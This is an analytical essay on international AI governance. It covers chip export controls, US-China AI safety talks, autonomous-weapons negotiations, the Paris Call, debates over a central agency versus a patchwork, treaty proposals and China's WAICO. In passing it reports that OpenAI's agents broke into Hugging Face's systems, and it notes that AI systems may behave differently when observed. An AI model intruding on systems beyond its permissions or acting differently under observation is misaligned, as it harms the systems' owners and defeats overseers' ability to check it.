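Supplier clubs can restrict exports without a universal treaty. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries follow common guidelines on what they export and to whom. Similar groups cover missiles, conventional arms, and the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. A club for AI would mainly control chips.

Klein and Patrick thought such a club would face a dilemma over China, because the West wanted to deprive China of technology while encouraging it to behave responsibly. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and begun bringing in Japan and the Netherlands. A wider club might lead China to form a rival one. They also expected limits on models and algorithms to be harder to enforce than limits on hardware, and warned that governments would need to oversee companies much more closely.

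American policy since then has been erratic. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted most of the world into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A supplier club depends on all its members refusing the same buyers, which is difficult if the largest supplier treats its restrictions as negotiable.

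The paper's forecast about models needs qualifying, because a government can enforce limits on a model that a company runs on its own servers, as Washington's directive to Anthropic showed, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Confidence-building measures are less demanding than inspections or export controls. The standard example is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Others include observing military exercises and exchanging information about forces. For AI, Klein and Patrick mention shared testing standards, information about deployments of AI-enabled systems, and statements of how autonomous systems should behave. They also suggest codes of conduct for critical areas such as nuclear weapons.

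In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping came close to the last of these when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and had no means of verification.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quoted former officials who thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls.

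Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The two rivals agreed on a warning channel while still disagreeing about chips, which is probably the best support so far for the exception Klein and Patrick made for crisis preparedness. Keeping the subjects separate seems to have helped, and a single negotiation covering everything might have stalled over export controls.

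However, the arrangement lacks detail. Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Both questions matter because an AI incident may be harder to recognise than a missile launch, which is obvious to both sides. A company could take weeks to understand what its own agents have done.

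The talks are also tied to trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. At the Washington summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. China cut off several military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks in the same way. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. That habit would be hard to form if the talks kept stopping.

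### Autonomous weapons

Klein and Patrick thought a treaty banning or severely limiting autonomous weapons was unrealistic, because the United States and other military powers wanted to develop them. The two saw more hope in agreeing on basic principles, especially on how existing humanitarian law applies to such weapons.

Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The decisive meeting took place in Geneva in November, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous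 weapons*.

Governments have not agreed to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. They have until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening it.

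The pessimism about a treaty was justified, at least in this forum, but supporters of a ban could still negotiate one elsewhere. When the same convention produced only limited rules on landmines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside it and signed the treaty in 1997. Klein and Patrick treat such forum shopping mainly as a danger, but in this case it got around a veto. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out the countries that matter most, though it might still make the weapons less acceptable.

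### Warning of a crisis

For early warning, Klein and Patrick look to finance, health and astronomy. None of the three transfers easily to AI:

| Model | How it works | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | G20 body, set up in 2009, that works with the International Monetary Fund on early-warning exercises | Supervisors can demand data from banks, but AI developers often choose what to disclose |
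| Disease surveillance | A WHO hub supports monitoring in more than 150 countries, and a network of over 250 institutions helps respond | Governments sometimes hide outbreaks to protect trade, and companies have similar reasons to hide incidents |
| Asteroid tracking | Astronomers share observations and plan for an impact | Anyone with a good telescope can check an orbit, but outsiders can't check an unreleased model |

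The asteroid comparison is useful only for showing that governments will prepare for unlikely disasters. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the nearby objects more than a kilometre wide, and none of those is on course to hit Earth. Unlike asteroids, AI systems may behave differently when they are being observed, and companies can profit from work that increases the danger.

When the Carnegie paper appeared, the OECD was tracking AI incidents and working on a way for people to report them directly. In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting format. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The OECD format makes reports easier to compare, but it doesn't oblige anyone outside the EU to submit them.

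The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, issued at a meeting hosted by President Macron, is the broadest recent attempt to fill that gap. In the declaration, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, accept responsibility according to their roles, and commit to sharing information about incidents. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

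That last promise is more specific than most international texts on AI. Other promises are easier to avoid. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and there are no shared limits on how much risk is acceptable. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

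Published lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

This is the kind of small multistakeholder arrangement that Klein and Patrick expected, and it gives companies a formal role that the US–China channel doesn't. OpenAI signed it, as did Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer. But its detailed wording on such incidents is among the weakest in the text. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

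## Would a single agency do better than a patchwork?

Results like the Paris Call's weak wording on incidents make a single agency attractive, because an agency with legal powers could require companies to report incidents. But a single agency would also have drawbacks, and researchers were comparing it with a patchwork before the Carnegie paper appeared.

### What centralising would gain and lose

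In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp look for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, governs most trade, while environmental rules are spread over hundreds of agreements.

They see two main advantages in a central body:

- **Power.** Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. No environmental body has that kind of influence. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs, chemicals that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments took almost thirty years to resolve the conflict.
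- **Cost.** One body needs fewer meetings, secretariats and experts than many. This matters most to poor countries and civil society groups, which can't afford to attend everything.

The Montreal Protocol therefore supports the case for regime complexes less than it first appears to. It unintentionally helped the climate a great deal, but also did it some unintended harm.

On the other side, they give three reasons for caution:

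- **Slowness.** The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks also became slower as they grew: 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, but 125 parties needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986.
- **Brittleness.** A central body can fail to adapt, and an ineffective one can block better efforts. The International Labour Organization, which Klein and Patrick admire for including employers and workers, struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s.
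- **Breadth against depth.** Strict rules put countries off joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

A single agency might or might not handle forum shopping and coordination better than a patchwork. A well-designed central body could discourage governments from picking whichever forum suits them, but changing forums sometimes breaks a deadlock. Separate institutions can also become coordinated without a central body, as trade agreements did before they came together in the WTO, though that took decades.

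Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a powerful, adaptable body with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, work together and fill gaps. Their position is more cautious than the Carnegie paper's claim that a decentralised approach suits AI, and it leaves open the possibility that a good agency would be better than any patchwork.

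### Two defences of the patchwork

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reached much the same conclusion as Klein and Patrick. It calls the existing institutions a "weak" regime complex. A few of them build on each other's work, but most operate separately, and their shared principles are vague enough to allow opposite policies. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, for example, yet the EU restricts facial recognition while China permits systems that identify people's ethnicity.

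The proposed remedy is to strengthen existing institutions, which would align their targets, share information, form partnerships and agree on ways to resolve conflicts. An expert body would give them common evidence. The OECD could fill that role temporarily, ideally with a G20 mandate to make up for its narrow membership. The UN Scientific Panel has since taken on part of this role.

Roberts and colleagues think an "IAEA for AI" would not be viable. Its mandate would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology, there is little agreement on which harms it should address, and it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

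These are good arguments against an agency for all of AI, but they are weaker against an inspectorate for the largest training runs. Roberts and colleagues also say that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, but this is doubtful for the most advanced chips.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy* and treat overlap as a strength. Writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, they compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute traffic when one route fails. They see overlapping efforts as experiments, some of which will succeed. They call attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited", and point out how quickly governments produced the Hiroshima Process, the White House commitments and the Bletchley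 declaration after ChatGPT appeared.

The internet is a good comparison for technical standards, because a network that ignores the common protocols cuts itself off, but a poor one for safety rules, because a company that ignores them may get ahead of its competitors. The examples of speed are all voluntary texts, and writing one quickly is much easier than changing what companies do. Meta and Microsoft fund both think tanks, which say that donations don't influence their findings.

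The UN advisory body took a middle position in its final report of September 2024. It recommended seven measures, including the scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat. It didn't recommend a new agency, but said that if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Klein and Patrick had used the group's interim report as their main evidence that interest in a single institution had faded. The final report suggests that the experts thought it was too early for an agency but hadn't rejected the idea.

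### Enforcement, power and empty promises

One objection to a regime complex built on voluntary promises is that nobody can stop a company from developing a dangerous system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers find existing efforts insufficient because advanced AI doesn't face the oversight that other high-risk industries do.

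One reply to the concern that a patchwork would lack enforcement is that governments can enforce rules at home, as the EU does with fines. Another is that an international agency might not enforce much either. The IAEA depends on the UN Security Council to act on its reports, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, both have vetoes there. An AI agency on the same model could put pressure on a small country but not on either of them.

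That reply is convincing about punishment but not about inspection. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept real limits without a way to check that the other is complying, and none of the existing voluntary bodies can do this checking. If a single agency has an advantage, it is probably in verification.

Another worry is that having many forums favours the powerful. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note that the United States led most of the successful attempts to move an issue between forums. Rich countries resisted a UN trade body's efforts on intellectual property, then moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Companies can benefit too. Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that a multinational can choose the most lenient jurisdiction, an option not open to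 a poor community subject to automated decisions about credit or policing.

Central institutions don't remove these inequalities, however. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the start, and may have just formalized American power. A single agency would also give lobbyists a single target. The objection to a patchwork is most convincing about participation, since a small country can send experts to one annual meeting more easily than to a dozen. But that supports having at least one forum open to everyone, which the UN Global Dialogue now provides, more than it supports a single regulator.

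Floridi, one of the four scholars who argued in 2024 for strengthening the regime complex, complains mainly that new declarations can replace action. He compares declarations to money, because each is worth less if institutions keep issuing them without enforcement. They can also do harm by letting politicians claim progress and by taking up the time of people who might have campaigned for binding rules.

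He distinguishes soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that substitutes for them, and suggests looking for four features:

1. a review mechanism or an expiry date;
2. a timetable for a binding agreement;
3. specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
4. some duty to monitor or report.

In his assessment, the UNESCO recommendation and the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have none or almost none of these. Only the OECD principles arguably pass.

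The usual reply is that soft law often comes before binding law. The EU's data protection law and its AI Act both drew on earlier non-binding principles. Floridi accepts this, but says data protection had a dominant regulator and a well-defined subject, and AI has neither at the international level. He is probably too hard on Bletchley, which led to a scientific report that has now appeared twice. The Council of Europe's convention shows that a binding text can follow years of declarations, even if this one leaves governments considerable discretion. The Paris Call does a little better than most on his test because it gives developers some specific duties.

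Floridi wants someone to have clear authority, but even he doesn't insist on a single agency. He thinks national regulators could provide that authority by recognising each other's rules and coordinating enforcement.

### A treaty inside the regime complex

Others would add binding law. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas examine the prospects for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. Governments took this approach to the ozone layer, agreeing in Vienna in 1985 to protect it and setting limits on particular chemicals two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The approach suits a changing technology because governments can add or revise protocols without renegotiating the whole treaty. The danger is that they sign the convention and then stall on the protocols. Governments adopted the climate convention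 in 1992, but its first binding targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005.

Scholefield and colleagues propose something more specific. They list the Carnegie paper among the proposals for international cooperation, but recommend a treaty that works as follows:

1. Governments set a threshold for the total number of calculations used to train a model.
2. Developers above the threshold have to pass audits of their models, their information security and their internal governance.
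3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
4. If the risks are unacceptable, the network can order a pause in development.

Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger, but officials can measure it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The paper reviews proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold range, and the EU's AI Act uses the highest for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. The audits are a bigger problem because Britain's AI institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so the network would often have to decide on a pause without clear evidence. China also isn't a member of the existing network of institutes, and it would be hard to win support in Washington for a pause that didn't bind Chinese companies.

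Either treaty could be part of a regime complex. The climate complex includes several treaties, and Klein and Patrick expect that some commitments on AI may eventually become binding. An inspectorate could have authority over companies training the largest models while the OECD, UNESCO and the standards bodies carried on as before. Only an agency that could overrule all the others would end the regime complex.

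The disagreement is therefore about whether governments should try to get binding control over the most capable models now or build up to it through voluntary arrangements, which is a narrower question than whether to have one institution or many. The Carnegie paper is persuasive that a treaty is difficult, but it doesn't show that voluntary arrangements will lead to binding control in time.

### Measuring the regime complex

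Klein and Patrick's first reason for preferring many institutions was that they could divide the work, and researchers have begun to measure how much they do. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* uses data from 2015 to 2024 to describe the field's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. He later coded more than a hundred institutions with Lundgren and Tallberg. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, summarise the result as a field with no hierarchy, concentrated in Europe, whose institutions differ only weakly in function.

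If many institutions are doing similar work, governments face the drawbacks of fragmentation without getting much specialisation in return, which is a problem for the Carnegie paper. The data aren't decisive, because they don't cover the newest bodies, and some of these have clearer jobs. The UN Scientific Panel assesses evidence, and the US–China channel handles incidents. But the data do suggest that having many institutions isn't enough to produce specialisation.

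Guey and colleagues looked at what institutions stand for. They coded fifteen institutions and agreements from public documents, scoring the emphasis on each principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored how open membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body, and gave a point for each of five formal features, such as a budget or a secretariat. These are some of the results:

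| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
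| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

WAICO is unusual in combining universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Only China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organisation, comes close. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, see a second pole forming in AI governance.

The scoring formula has three positive terms and two negative ones, so scores run from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act is at the bottom of the scale, but WAICO isn't at the top, and a text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 rather than 0. WAICO's score comes from founding statements, which tend to be broader than negotiated law. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that other readers might code some cases differently and that they haven't formally tested for this. They also chose the fifteen cases to represent four blocs, so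 it isn't surprising that blocs appear in the results.

### WAICO as a test of rivalry

The coding dates from June 2026, when WAICO was still a proposal. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

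Guey and colleagues had predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political conditions and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders defined it by shared democratic values. They seem to have been right about the developing countries and mostly right about the shared members, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both organizations, which suggests that some governments don't see a need to choose.

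WAICO resembles the contested multilateralism that Klein and Patrick warned about. China has set it up as an independent organisation outside the UN, without the United States or the EU, and its aims include "global governance". It can compete with the UN for the attention of developing countries and with Western institutions for influence over rules.

Some evidence also suggests that WAICO may complement the UN. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and has reason to stress his approval. In the same speech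 he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", which does not amount to endorsing any one country's organisation. His attendance shows that the UN wants to work with WAICO, but WAICO may still not defer to the UN.

Guey and colleagues think a third description fits best, in which WAICO helps developing countries agree on common positions and take them to larger forums. This seems plausible, since China stresses capacity building and WAICO has yet to produce rules that conflict with anyone else's. For now, it competes with other bodies for members more than over rules. It also has not prevented the two main powers from cooperating, as they announced their incident channel about ten weeks after the signing. A better test will come if WAICO issues its own safety standards or its members vote as a bloc at the UN.

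### Has the search for a single solution faded?

The United States is the biggest obstacle to any central body. In 2019, during President Trump's first term, it blocked a Canadian and French plan for an international AI panel at the G7, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States objects to supervision from above rather than to all cooperation, as the talks with China show. But an agency without it would have no authority over most of the leading AI companies.

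Guterres has nevertheless returned to the idea of a common solution. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

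This is less than the agency UN Secretary-General António Guterres favoured in 2023. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the UN Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel to build cooperation, including common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where people trust the technology because someone holds its makers to account, but he didn't say who would do this for AI.

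Klein and Patrick were right that the search for one institution to govern all of AI had faded, and it hasn't really revived. But the treaty proposals show that efforts to agree on one set of binding rules for the most dangerous systems never stopped, and the Secretary-General now supports them again. His term ends on 31 December 2026, before governments get their first real opportunity to respond, at the UN Global Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027. They are supposed to agree there on "common understandings", and the United States will have a say in the wording.
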